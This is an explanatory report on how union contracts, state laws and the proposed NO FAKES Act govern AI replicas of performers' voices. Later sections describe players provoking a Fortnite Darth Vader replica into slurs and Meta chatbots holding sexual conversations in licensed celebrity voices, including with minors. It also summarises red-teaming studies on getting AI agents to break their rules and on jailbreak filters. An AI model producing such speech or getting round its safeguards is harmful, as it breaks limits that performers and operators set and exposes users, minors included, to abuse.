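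The union's minimum terms don't include an end date, but an actor with enough leverage could negotiate one. Her contract might let the developer use the live voice for two years, after which it would have to renew the license or replace her. This would give the developer time to prepare a substitute and spare players the sudden loss of a character.

### Training other AI systems

Deleting a replica does not affect other AI systems trained on the same performances. A general video model might learn from thousands of actors without being a replica of any of them, so the rules on replicas would not cover it. Removing one actor's work from the model could require developers to retrain it.

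The commercials contract requires producers to get the union's consent before using performances made under it to train generative AI, or letting anyone else do so. The rule applies whether or not anyone is paid, and it covers training done after the 2025 contract took effect, even on performances that are decades old. Because the union decides, an individual actor can neither veto the training nor approve it alone.

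The studio contract entitles the union to notice of a training license and, if it asks, a meeting to discuss the terms, including any payment. The union can't block the license, and these rights apply only to paid licenses to outside companies for publicly available systems.

Under this clause, a studio would not have to tell the union if it trained its own private model on its film library or licensed the library to a sister company. The clause will still give the union a better idea of what performances are worth as training data when it negotiates the next contract, though some of the systems it wants to bargain over will already have been trained by then.

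The commercials rule is much stronger, but a sale weakens it. A producer that has transferred a commercial is no longer responsible for whether the buyer follows the training rule. The transfer form binds the buyer to the contract under which the commercial was made, so the buyer of a 2010 commercial might argue that it never accepted a rule written in 2025. The union would answer that the rule also covers old performances.

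### One replica through a strike, a sale and a bankruptcy

Suppose that in 2028 a studio scans an actor who plays a ship's doctor in a television series. She agrees to let the studio use her replica for scenes of the doctor's spacewalks.

In July 2030, after the contract expires, the union calls a strike. The studio wants to generate one more spacewalk and repair a muffled word in a finished episode. It can probably repair the word, but it must wait until the strike ends to generate the spacewalk, even though the actor agreed to such scenes in 2028. During the strike, it must keep the replica secure, and it still owes residuals on completed episodes.

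If the doctor were instead a live character in a game, she would keep talking to players. The developer would owe the actor nothing more, because it had already paid the flat fee.

After the strike, the studio sells the series and the replica to a small streaming company. The actor's possible claims, and whom they would be against, depend on whether the sale meets both of the contract's conditions.

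| What the streaming company does | Union approves its finances and it accepts the rules | Either condition is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the replica without consent | Streaming company is responsible | Studio remains responsible |
| Fails to pay for replica work | Streaming company owes the actor | Actor can look to the studio |
| Goes bankrupt | Actor joins the other creditors | Actor can still look to the studio |

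Two years later, the streaming company runs out of money. If the union approved the sale, the studio is no longer responsible, so the actor may be worse off than if the union had refused. The union judged the streaming company's finances at the time of the sale, and the Association of Talent Agents' summary includes no provision that would make the studio liable again if those finances later collapse.

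The bankrupt streaming company's remaining assets include the replica, and an AI voice company that has never signed a union contract offers to buy it. The streaming company is still supposed to ensure that the new owner follows the rules, but it has no money, so the actor could recover little by bringing a claim against it. She could argue that she agreed only to spacewalks in one series, so the streaming company can't sell permission for other uses. The voice company might reply that it bought the replica free of earlier contractual claims. It is unclear who would win, and the actor might do better with a state law that binds even those who have signed no contract.

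If the replica had been made for a commercial in 2028, the producer would probably have had to delete it before the bankruptcy, leaving no replica for the voice company to buy, unless the actor had agreed to let the producer keep it.

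## State laws against unauthorized replicas

A performer trying to stop an AI voice company that bought her replica from a bankrupt producer would find the broadest protection in Tennessee.

### What Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024. It amended a 1984 statute that protected names, photographs and likenesses but not voices. As passed by the General Assembly, the act gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness "in any medium in any manner".

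Because this is a property right, a performer can license it, leave it to her heirs or sell it outright. The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until two years pass without commercial use. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes to the old statute, shows that legislators added a generous definition of use that includes keeping a recording on sale. The heirs of a singer whose albums stay on sale may therefore never lose the right.

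The law professor Jennifer Rothman has long argued that transferable publicity rights can leave someone else in control of a person's identity. An actor who accepted terms like those in the Galaxy casting, which assign every right in her voice to a publisher, might have no rights left to enforce. The act's test is whether "the individual" authorized a use, so she could argue that her own permission still matters, but the publisher would reply that she had sold it.

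The act allows three kinds of claim:

1. **Advertising and sales.** A person knowingly uses someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, sell or raise funds without prior consent.
2. **Making a replica available.** A person publishes, performs, transmits or otherwise makes available someone's voice or likeness, knowing that its use was not authorized.
3. **Supplying a tool.** A person distributes technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that making these available was not authorized.

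The first claim largely continues the 1984 law. JD Supra's *The King Is Dead, Long Live the King* points out that the second applies regardless of purpose. Someone who posts a cloned voice reading a poem could therefore be liable without selling anything. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* also warns that noncommercial deepfakes could create liability.

That warning is more convincing for voices than for faces, because the act still defines "likeness" as the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes" but puts no such limit on "voice". The second claim therefore covers a fake audio clip posted as a joke but may not cover a silent fake video posted as one.

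The third claim clearly covers a website that offers only a clone of one actor. It probably doesn't cover a general system that can copy anybody from three seconds of audio, because the system's main purpose is not to reproduce any particular person's voice. A platform with a library of 500 cloned actors is harder to classify. An actor could argue that each voice is a separate tool, and the platform could answer that a court should consider the service as a whole.

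These claims are often weakest on whether the defendant knew the use was unauthorized. A podcaster who pays for a voice from a library labeled "fully licensed" may honestly believe the label, at least until the actor writes to complain. Legislators were stricter with newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media, which can be liable for an advertisement if they reasonably should have known that the use was unauthorized.

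### Who can sue, and for what

A record company can also sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the performer or an exclusive license to distribute her recordings. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawsuit. But the act doesn't require the company to get her agreement before suing, and the company may seek a license fee, for example, when she wants the clone taken down. Film studios and game companies have no equivalent right, so an actor without a recording career must usually sue for herself.

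A court can order the defendant to stop, and it can have equipment seized and copies destroyed. The performer can recover her actual losses, plus any profits from the use that aren't already counted in those losses. The act sets no minimum award, so an unknown actor may recover very little from a hobbyist who distributed a clone of her voice for free. Only members of the armed forces can recover triple damages and attorney's fees under the act. Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class of misdemeanor in Tennessee.

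### The argument over breadth

Critics object that the act covers far more than AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's question about cover bands applies equally to a comedian who imitates a country singer in a Nashville club, because the comedian is simulating an identifiable voice in public and knows that the singer hasn't given permission.

The comedian would presumably rely on the exemption for satire and parody. The act also exempts news, criticism, scholarship, fleeting uses, and portrayals of real people as themselves that don't falsely appear to be authentic recordings. All of these exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so he would have to win a constitutional argument he could have made without the exemption. Before 2024, the statute exempted news and sports coverage without that condition, so the new text protects journalists less in this respect.

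Prominent songwriters, musicians and music organizations supported the act. The old law dealt mainly with advertising and sales promotion, so it was poorly suited to a fake song that a fan uploads for free. Defenders can also point out that the second and third claims require knowledge, and that the Constitution protects the comedian regardless of what the statute says.

They are probably right that the comedian would win, but a tribute singer who can't pay a lawyer might still cancel a show after receiving a threatening letter. Tennessee also didn't need such broad wording to deal with voice clones. California's definition covers only computer-generated replicas, so it would exclude the comedian from the start.

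### Performers who have died

California's AB 1836, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, covers replicas of dead performers in films, other expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent from the holders of the performer's rights owes $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is higher. The protection lasts for 70 years after death. The law has exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and biographical works, but a biographical film loses its exception if it creates the false impression that a replica is an authentic recording.

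New York has protected dead performers from unauthorized replicas since 2021, but the original law let producers avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer that the family hadn't approved the replica. This was of little use to families who wanted to prevent the performance. An amendment that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 shifted the emphasis from disclaimers to consent from heirs or executors.

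Both laws leave the decision to the rights holders, who may need the money or may never have discussed AI with the performer. An actor who objects to posthumous roles should therefore put that in writing.

### Recordings sold for limited purposes

The most detailed ruling on cloned voices of living performers is the federal decision in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025). The judge was deciding only which of Lehrman and Sage's claims could proceed, so he had to accept the actors' account of the facts as true.

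In May 2020, an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the buyer would use the recordings for nothing else, and he earned $1,200. The previous year, Sage had earned $400 for recording what her buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lehrman's buyer was an employee of Lovo, and the actors say Sage's was one of its founders.

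In 2023, the actors Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes narrated by an artificial voice that sounded identical to Lehrman's. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers objected, Lovo replied that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible, and that it had removed both voices. The actors said the voices were still available.

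Judge Oetken allowed the contract claims to proceed. Lovo argued that the parties had no adequate written agreement, but he found that the Fiverr messages, including questions the actors asked before delivering their work, could be enough because they described the recordings, the price and the limits on use. He also found that an anonymous screen name could serve as a signature.

Fiverr's terms also weakened Lovo's position. Buyers of voice recordings got only basic rights unless they paid extra for commercial use, and Lovo conceded that it hadn't bought the extra rights.

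The actors could also proceed under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which prohibit the unauthorized commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice. Lovo argued that the state's provision on replicas of the dead implied that living people had no such protection. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the judge disagreed because the law had covered living people before legislators added protection for the dead. He also allowed claims under the state's consumer protection law.

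Most of the federal claims failed. The judge feared that treating an ordinary voice as a trademark would let companies buy and enforce permanent rights in someone's identity. He cited a case in which the Cousteau Society used such rights against Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter. According to the actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), one copyright claim survived and the actors could revise another. The surviving claim concerned Sage's actual recordings, which Lovo had played to investors. Copyright in a recording doesn't stop someone from generating new speech that sounds like it.

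The actors then filed a new complaint, and Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the complaint's claim about AI training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lehrman v. Lovo*. The judge never ruled on that request. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the judge paused the case on May 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

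Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice the company used without permission. Lovo had advertised that it built its system from thousands of voices. If 1,000 performers split the assets equally, each would receive about $245, which is less than Lovo paid Sage for her recordings.

### A licensed replica that exceeds its license

Lehrman and Sage never agreed to any replica. The case is harder when a performer licenses a replica that then produces speech the license doesn't cover.

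Suppose an actor licenses a replica of her voice to a navigation company for driving directions, and the company uses it in an insurance commercial. If the commercial only breaches her contract, she can sue the company but probably not the insurer that paid for the commercial. If it is also an unauthorized use under state law, she may have a claim against both.

Tennessee's wording favors her on the second claim, which depends on whether the person knew that "use of the voice or likeness was not authorized", so permission to create the replica shouldn't be enough to defeat it. She authorized driving directions, and a commercial is a different use. The claim about tools is much weaker, because she authorized the company to offer a product that speaks in her voice.

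The company might reply that she authorized the use of her voice and that any dispute over the details is a matter of contract law. Courts face a similar problem in copyright cases, where they separate the scope of a license from the other promises in the contract. A publisher that prints a book in a country its license doesn't cover infringes the copyright, while one that pays the author late usually only breaks the contract.

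If Tennessee courts borrowed that distinction, the outcome of a case could depend on the wording of the license. The clause "The company may use the replica only for driving directions" limits what the actor authorized. The clause "The company will take care to prevent offensive speech" is a promise about the company's conduct, and breaking it might not make the speech an unauthorized use.

New York law also supports the actor. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), the state's highest court wrote that a defendant's protection is no broader than the consent it received. *Lovo* shows that the same conduct can support both a contract claim and a statutory one, at least early in a case. But the New York statute covers only advertising and trade, and courts have often declined to apply it to news and artistic works. Those limits could help a game maker.

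The claims diverge further when nobody at the company chose the words.

| What happens | Breach of contract | Tennessee | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company puts the replica in an insurance commercial | Yes | Strong claim, because the company knows the limits of the license | Strong claim, because the use is advertising |
| A customer makes the replica praise a politician and posts the clip | Depends on what the company promised to prevent | Possible claim against the customer, if he knew the use was unauthorized | Weak claim if he had no commercial purpose |
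| The app improvises an insult while answering a driver | Depends on the license | Weak claim until the company knows | Possible claim if the insult counts as a use for trade |

Tennessee's act leaves unclear whether the company is liable for another improvised insult once a first complaint has shown it that its system sometimes exceeds the license. The company doesn't know about the next insult until the app has spoken it. The actor would argue that leaving the system running after the complaint is enough, while the company would argue that the act requires knowledge of a particular use. New York's statute avoids this problem by letting a performer seek ordinary damages without proving that the defendant knew the use was unauthorized.

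### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, in the fall of 2025. Its policy required people to opt in before users could generate their voice and likeness, but users produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA.

On October 20, 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agency groups issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards against replicas of people who had not opted in. No court ruled on whether the videos were illegal.

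Bryan Cranston would have had difficulty using Tennessee's claim about tools against OpenAI, because Sora's main purpose was not to produce replicas of him. He might have had a better claim against a user who posted a video with his voice, but suing one user wouldn't have stopped the others. A change to Sora could block all users from making such videos, and he got that change within weeks.

He was also famous and had a union and powerful agents. The agreement gave unknown actors no procedure for demanding the same response. It also has less practical value now because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora.

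### The NO FAKES Act

Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn have proposed a federal right that would apply in every state. Their bill, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would let people sue over unauthorized replicas and products designed mainly to make them. Websites that host users' uploads would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. A defendant couldn't escape liability by labeling the replica as AI-generated or unauthorized.

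The Judiciary Committee made a small wording change that matters a great deal for licensed replicas. The test in the version introduced in May was whether a company knew that it was dealing with "a digital replica that was not authorized". The navigation company could have argued that its replica was authorized, however it later used the replica. The committee's version refers to a replica "the use of which was not authorized", which makes that argument much less convincing.

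The bill is more lenient about live speech. A company that isn't an online service would not be liable if it removed the material as soon as feasible after learning of the violation. If the navigation company deleted any copy of the insult and stopped the app from repeating it, it might owe the actor nothing under the bill.

The bill would also limit a living adult's license to ten years and require a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These rules wouldn't apply to a license under a union contract that addresses replicas. Unlike Tennessee's law, the bill would prevent people from selling the underlying right during their lifetime. The committee added that people couldn't lose the right through bankruptcy or a court order either. If a company holding a license went bankrupt, its trustee might still try to sell the license.

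The committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18, 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass it through the full Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the bill in committee but said it might threaten satire, including the AI images that President Trump shares.

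The bill exempts satire, parody and commentary if the use is "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest. Cruz's objection still has some merit, because a website that receives a complaint may find it safer to remove a joke than to judge whether it qualifies. To discourage bad complaints, the bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false ones.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

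### Could Congress override the state laws?

A proposed five-year ban on state AI regulation failed in 2025 during negotiations over a large budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. In 2026, negotiators tried to combine the NO FAKES Act with an override of state AI laws and rules on children's online safety. According to Raw Story, Senator Ted Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. Congress does not appear to have passed any general override since then.

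The NO FAKES Act would override state law more narrowly. It would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but preserve claims that already existed on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's act would survive, and so would AB 1836, which took effect one day before the cutoff. New York's older protection for dead performers would also survive, but their heirs might lose any protection that the December 2025 amendment added for films and recordings.

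## Whether contracts can control what a live replica says

The union contracts and state laws mostly control who may use a performer's voice. In a live replica, software also chooses the words while a member of the public is listening. Whether a contract can govern those words depends on how the replica works and who runs each part of it.

### From a player's question to a spoken reply

Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a system that gives speech to NPCs, or non-player characters, the characters in a game that no player controls. A conversation involves four steps:

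1. A developer writes a prompt that sets out who the character is, what it knows and how it behaves.
2. When a player speaks, Google's language model Gemini processes the audio and writes a reply.
3. Epic's "safety layers" are supposed to keep the reply within its rules.
4. A voice model from the AI speech company ElevenLabs turns the text into sound.

The developer can have the game update the prompt during play. For example, the game might add to a castle guard's prompt that the player has reached a certain level, and it can open the gate if the player persuades the guard. Characters' replies also depend on what happened earlier in the session. The same question can therefore get different answers at different points in the game, so the developer can't test every conversation in advance.

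The simplest safety layer is a list of forbidden words, which catches slurs but misses insults made of ordinary words. A second AI model can catch more by judging the whole reply in context, but it sometimes blocks harmless lines. This problem is worse for a villain character, who is supposed to threaten people.

Checking a reply also takes time. Some systems start speaking a reply before the language model has finished writing it, so a filter may detect a problem after the player has already heard part of it. Waiting for the complete reply is safer but makes the character slower to answer.

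| Part | Who usually controls it | Terms of the game contract that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Character prompt | Game company, or a creator using its tools | Description of the role and any sensitive content |
| Language model | AI supplier | None directly, though the developer must disclose live use |
| Filters | AI supplier and game company | None directly |
| Voice model | Voice supplier or game company | Definition of a replica, consent and pay |

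Most of the performer's protections concern the voice model, which converts any text it receives into speech. A language model generates that text, and its supplier usually has no contract with the performer or her union.

A game company can't avoid its obligations by outsourcing the voice. The employers' May 2025 offer, as published by SAG-AFTRA, covered a replica that an employer created "directly or through a third party". If the replica says something the performer never agreed to, she can complain to the game company, which then has to fix its own prompt and filters or persuade a supplier to act. The supplier might also replace the language model with a newer version that responds differently to the same prompt, which would change the character's behavior without any change to the performer's voice or consent form.

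### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

Epic and Disney announced on May 16, 2025, that players of *Fortnite* could talk to Darth Vader and plan strategy with him. James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films, had died the previous September. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica* reports that Jones had signed an agreement in 2022 letting the film company Lucasfilm create replicas of his voice for future uses of the character. Epic said it had worked with his estate. His family publicly supported the project and said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing Vader's voice.

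Few replicas of a dead performer will have better evidence of consent, since Jones agreed during his lifetime and his family agreed after his death. But the terms of his 2022 agreement are not public, so it is unclear whether he limited what Vader could say.

Players soon got Vader to curse and use slurs, according to LeBlanc's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* (2025). PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* reports that Epic released a hotfix, a quick update to a game already in use, before the following Monday. Players could also report anything Vader said, Gameranx noted, though only after someone had heard it. Epic does not appear to have published how many of Vader's replies broke its rules before or after the fix.

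On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's game contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) alleges that the company changed working conditions by using AI voices to replace work the contract covered, without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain. The charge doesn't mention the swearing or the slurs.

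In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA said it supported the right of members and their estates to control replicas. It objected on behalf of other members, who had previously been hired to match Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in games. The union was therefore protecting the jobs of actors who could imitate Jones, and it would have had the same complaint whatever the replica said.

Proskauer also described the dispute as one about process rather than the technology. It noted that union contracts often contain a management-rights clause, which may let an employer introduce new technology without further bargaining. If Llama's contract had such a clause, the company could have relied on it. If the union had won anyway, Llama might have had to bargain, and the union could have asked for limits on Vader's speech, though the charge itself did not ask the labor board to set any.

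The board never ruled on the charge. The NLRB's docket, *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), shows that the board approved a request to withdraw the charge on July 16, 2025, and closed the case. Union members had ratified the new game contract, which covers Llama, one week earlier, according to TRT World. The timing suggests that the contract settled the matter, but board staff may instead have decided not to pursue the charge. When they decide this, they first let the party that filed the charge withdraw it, according to the Center for American Progress. The board's public data don't give reasons for withdrawals.

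The new contract might not have helped much even if it had been in force when Vader launched. If Epic's suppliers built the voice mainly from Jones's film work, it would be an independently created replica, and Jones might not have met the three-year rule. Even if he had, Lucasfilm may have qualified for the exception for authorized third parties that Davis+Gilbert describes. Epic could then have used the voice without giving the estate the contract's disclosures about live speech or offensive content.

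In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA had asked for broader protection for any use of a replica, regardless of where or when the original performance took place. In their later offer, the employers instead acknowledged that its rules did not address all possible replicas. For replicas outside those rules, they promised to comply with the law and accepted that it might require consent and bargaining.

### Characters built by *Fortnite* creators

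Epic Games announced in *State of Unreal 2025 highlights for Fortnite creators* (2025) that it would share the technology behind Vader with people who build their own games inside *Fortnite*. It released an experimental version on April 16, 2026. Creators could write a character's personality, choose its voice and test it, but couldn't publish it to players until a later beta release.

Epic's rules for these creators are more specific than the performers' contract about how a character may behave. Creators must not design a character to give medical or mental health guidance, act as a romantic partner, or get around Epic's safety systems. Creators who break the rules can lose their accounts.

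But Epic's rules mostly govern how a creator designs a character. Someone who writes a harmless shopkeeper has followed them even if the shopkeeper later insults a customer. Epic relies on software to control individual replies. Although it writes the rules and can ban anyone who breaks them, it doesn't make creators guarantee every sentence their characters speak. A performer has much less power over a game company than Epic has over creators, so is unlikely to get such a guarantee.

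If a voice supplier offered a performer's replica on the tool's menu of voices, thousands of creators could write prompts for it under her single consent without seeing her contract. Even if she had agreed only to a specific use, such as "characters in family games", keeping the replica within that description would depend on people who didn't know it existed.

### Meta's celebrity voices

Meta licensed the voices of several performers for its AI assistant, including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and John Cena, in deals worth up to seven figures. Horwitz (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* that the company had assured the performers it would prevent sexually explicit use of their voices. The newspaper tested Meta's chatbots over several months and found that they would hold sexual conversations in the celebrities' voices, including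 with accounts registered to minors.

Meta called the tests manufactured and said they did not reflect how people normally used the product. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period. Meta also blocked accounts registered to minors from using the main assistant for sexual role-play and sharply restricted explicit audio conversations in the licensed voices.

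Meta's objection has some force as a point about how often these failures happen, since testers who look for failures will find more of them than ordinary users do. It is a weaker answer to the performers, because they had been told that Meta would prevent this use of their voices, and a journalist who provokes such a conversation still gets it in Judi Dench's voice.

Epic tried to stop Vader from using slurs, but its safeguards failed. According to Horwitz, Meta had instead deliberately loosened its limits to make the chatbots more engaging, and had allowed some explicit content in romantic role-play. A better filter would not have solved that problem, because Meta would still have decided what the filter allowed. The performers needed a contract term that stopped Meta from relaxing the limits without asking them. It is not publicly known whether the assurances they received were written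 into their contracts.

### What a developer promises when it discloses content

Some supporters of the current approach would argue that the game contract already controls live speech through its disclosure rules. If a developer tells a performer there will be no slurs and her replica then uses one, she never consented to that use. Under the automatic loss of consent that Slator reported, the developer could lose the right to generate more dialogue for a major character, so it has a strong reason to install good filters.

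This approach also lets the developer decide how to meet its obligations. If the union had written a particular type of filter into the contract in 2025, developers might have had to use it until 2028. A performer who can't accept any risk of the replica saying a slur can refuse real-time generation and allow only lines that someone checks before release.

Critics can reply that describing a job doesn't set a standard for how well a machine must do it. The wording of the employers' offer supports them. For an independently created replica, the developer had to disclose whether profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs "are required". That question makes sense for a script, because an actor either has to say the word or doesn't. No live character needs to use a slur, so a developer can truthfully answer no, even if a player later gets the character to use one.

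The final contract may have the same weakness. Technology Law describes the disclosure as covering whether the performer "will be asked to deal with" sensitive content, which again concerns what the developer plans. Neither the employers' offer nor the law firms' accounts of the final text mention any of the following:

- tests that a live replica must pass before release
- a rate of errors that the performer agrees to tolerate
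- a duty to monitor what the replica says
- a deadline for fixing it

The developer must give the performer a usage report within 90 days of release. It covers which characters used her replica and how the developer calculated her pay. A developer could complete it accurately without mentioning that her character had insulted people for a month.

Suppose the developer tells the actor that Captain Marr, the ferry captain in the earlier example, will now speak live and will not use slurs. The consequences depend on how an arbitrator reads the statement about slurs.

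| Reading of "no slurs" | A hostile player gets one slur out of Marr | The developer removes a filter to save money, and slurs become common |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of planned content | No breach | Probably no breach, unless the developer expected the slurs |
| A limit on what the actor permitted | Breach | Breach |
| A promise to take reasonable care | Breach only if the safeguards were poor | Probably a breach |

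Reading the statement as a promise of reasonable care gives the most sensible results but has the least support in the text, because the published terms don't specify what care a developer must take. The word "required" supports reading it as a forecast. The automatic loss of consent supports reading it as a limit, but an arbitrator may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for a single reply. Under that reading, one slur in millions of conversations would end the developer's right to use the voice, however careful the developer had been. To avoid that result, the arbitrator could decide that the "use" in question is the role as a whole. Consent would then lapse if the developer rewrote Marr as a foul-mouthed pirate, but not if she occasionally used foul language.

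Epic's quick fix to Vader does little to settle whether contracts can control what a live replica says. Epic acted before the new game contract existed, so the contract's disclosure rules can't have been the reason. Meta changed its chatbots after a major newspaper had investigated them. Both companies were using voices that millions of people recognized, and both faced embarrassing press coverage. If a game's ferry captain uses a slur in a replica of an unknown actor's voice, she can't count on that coverage, so she depends much more on what her contract requires.

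On the published wording, the critics have the better argument. Disclosure gives developers some reason to be careful, but it doesn't set how careful they must be. The employers' offer called for regular meetings with the union during the contract, including on how to enforce its AI terms, so the two sides have a chance to agree on a standard before 2028.

### How often a replica can fail

A standard would have to deal with the number of replies a popular character gives. As an illustration, suppose that one reply in 10,000 breaks a limit the performer set, and that the character gives 10 million replies:

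10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 breaches

If each play session contains 20 replies, those 10 million replies come from 500,000 sessions, and about one session in 500 contains a breach. Most players would never notice a problem, but the performer would have all 1,000 breaches to worry about because their voice is in every session.

Failures this rare are also easy to miss in testing. If a developer tests 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing no failure at all is:

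(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

If failures are rare, a short test will usually find none. The developer would need about 30,000 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 10,000. That figure holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and players who try to make a character misbehave will cause failures far more often than other players.

Measurements from 2025 show how large the difference can be. Meta's figure of 0.02%, or 2,000 sexual replies in 10 million, is twice the rate in the illustration. The company calculated it while defending itself, and it covers young users in general, most of whom were presumably not trying to provoke anything.

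*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The researchers then turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. These agents could look up data and carry out transactions, which gave attackers more to attack than a ferry captain would. But as at a game launch, a large crowd was competing to find the weak points.

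Good filters help considerably. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested filters designed to stop its model Claude from giving out dangerous information about weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the model's limits from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the increase was real, a character giving 10 million replies would refuse about 38,000 more harmless questions. Filters for slurs in a game might do better or worse, since they would be looking for different material.

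None of these studies tested a performer's licensed voice in a commercial game, and developers have since moved to newer models. The studies still make a promise of zero failures hard to believe. If a performer demands that promise, the developer will either refuse or make a promise it expects to break.

### A clause that covers behavior

A performer could instead ask the developer to promise particular tests, checks and repairs. For Captain Marr, the clause might read:

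> Developer may use Performer's vocal replica for Captain Marr's live dialogue in Lantern, on these conditions:
>
> 1. Marr will not use slurs, speak sexually, give medical advice, or support or attack a real religion or political party. She may swear mildly and threaten fictional characters.
> 2. Before release, Developer will test 30,000 ordinary replies and 3,000 replies to people trying to make Marr break condition 1. Developer will not release her if any ordinary reply, or more than 30 of the others, breaks condition 1.
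> 3. After release, Developer will keep the text of Marr's replies for 90 days and check a random 10,000 of them each month.
> 4. Within 24 hours of learning of a breach, Developer will fix its cause or switch off Marr's live speech until it has. Developer will tell Performer about the breach within three days.
> 5. Developer will repeat the tests before changing Marr's prompt, filters or language model, and will not loosen condition 1 without Performer's written consent.
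> 6. Developer will get the notice and access it needs to meet these conditions from its suppliers.

The limits in the first condition go beyond slurs and sexual content because a performer may care just as much about other subjects. During the strike, SAG-AFTRA's interim contract required companies to disclose dialogue about religion or politics and lines that demeaned a group of people. A clause about behavior can prohibit such dialogue rather than only require its disclosure. It should also list what the character *may* do, so that the parties don't argue later over things like a villain's threats.

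The fifth condition covers a company changing its own limits, as Meta reportedly did. It also covers a supplier replacing its language model, if the sixth condition gives the developer enough warning to rerun the tests.

Testing would be less expensive than it might appear from the numbers, because the developer can test the text without generating audio, and another AI model can read the replies and pass doubtful ones to a person. That model will make mistakes, so someone should also check a sample of the replies it approves. If one reply in 10,000 breaks the limits, a monthly sample of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one breach. This check would catch a serious decline quickly but could miss a small one for months.

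Developers would probably object most to the hostile tests. If testers succeeded as often as attackers did in the public competition, 3,000 attempts would produce about 100 failures, more than three times what the clause allows. A character with a narrow job should be easier to protect than an agent that handles data and money, because the developer can restrict Marr to talking about ferries, weather and monsters. But developers may find it easiest to pass by making her so cautious that nobody wants to talk to her. The results will also depend on the testers' skill, so the parties would need to agree on who does the testing.

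A famous actor might get these terms by refusing to license her voice without them. Most performers would need the union to win them for everyone, and employers that resisted much simpler rules in 2025 would surely resist these.

The developer could control Marr's words more reliably by generating 5,000 lines before release, having people check them all, and letting the language model choose which one she speaks. An approved line could still be tactless at the wrong moment, but she could not use a slur unless it was in the approved set. At the per-line rate, those lines would cost about $19,900, more than twice the minimum flat fee for generating her dialogue live.

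## How breaches are found and what can be ordered

An actor with a clause like Captain Marr's would still have to find out that the developer had broken it, and then get someone to order a remedy. Performers without such a clause rely on the union contracts' general rules about reports, records and arbitration.

### What a usage report reveals

The game contract's 90-day usage report covers the replica's characters and the performer's pay. Under the employers' May 2025 offer, which SAG-AFTRA published, a developer could either explain how it calculated that pay, for example by stating the number of lines, or report only "the negotiated payment". An actor on minimum pay can estimate the number of lines from the payment. For example, if she received $2,338, which is two session fees, her replica generated between 301 and 600 lines. An actor who negotiated a flat $5,000 can't estimate the number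 this way.

SAG-AFTRA had asked for both the quantity and the payment, along with a description of what the characters did. It argued that performers would struggle to check for themselves because a game can contain hundreds of hours of play.

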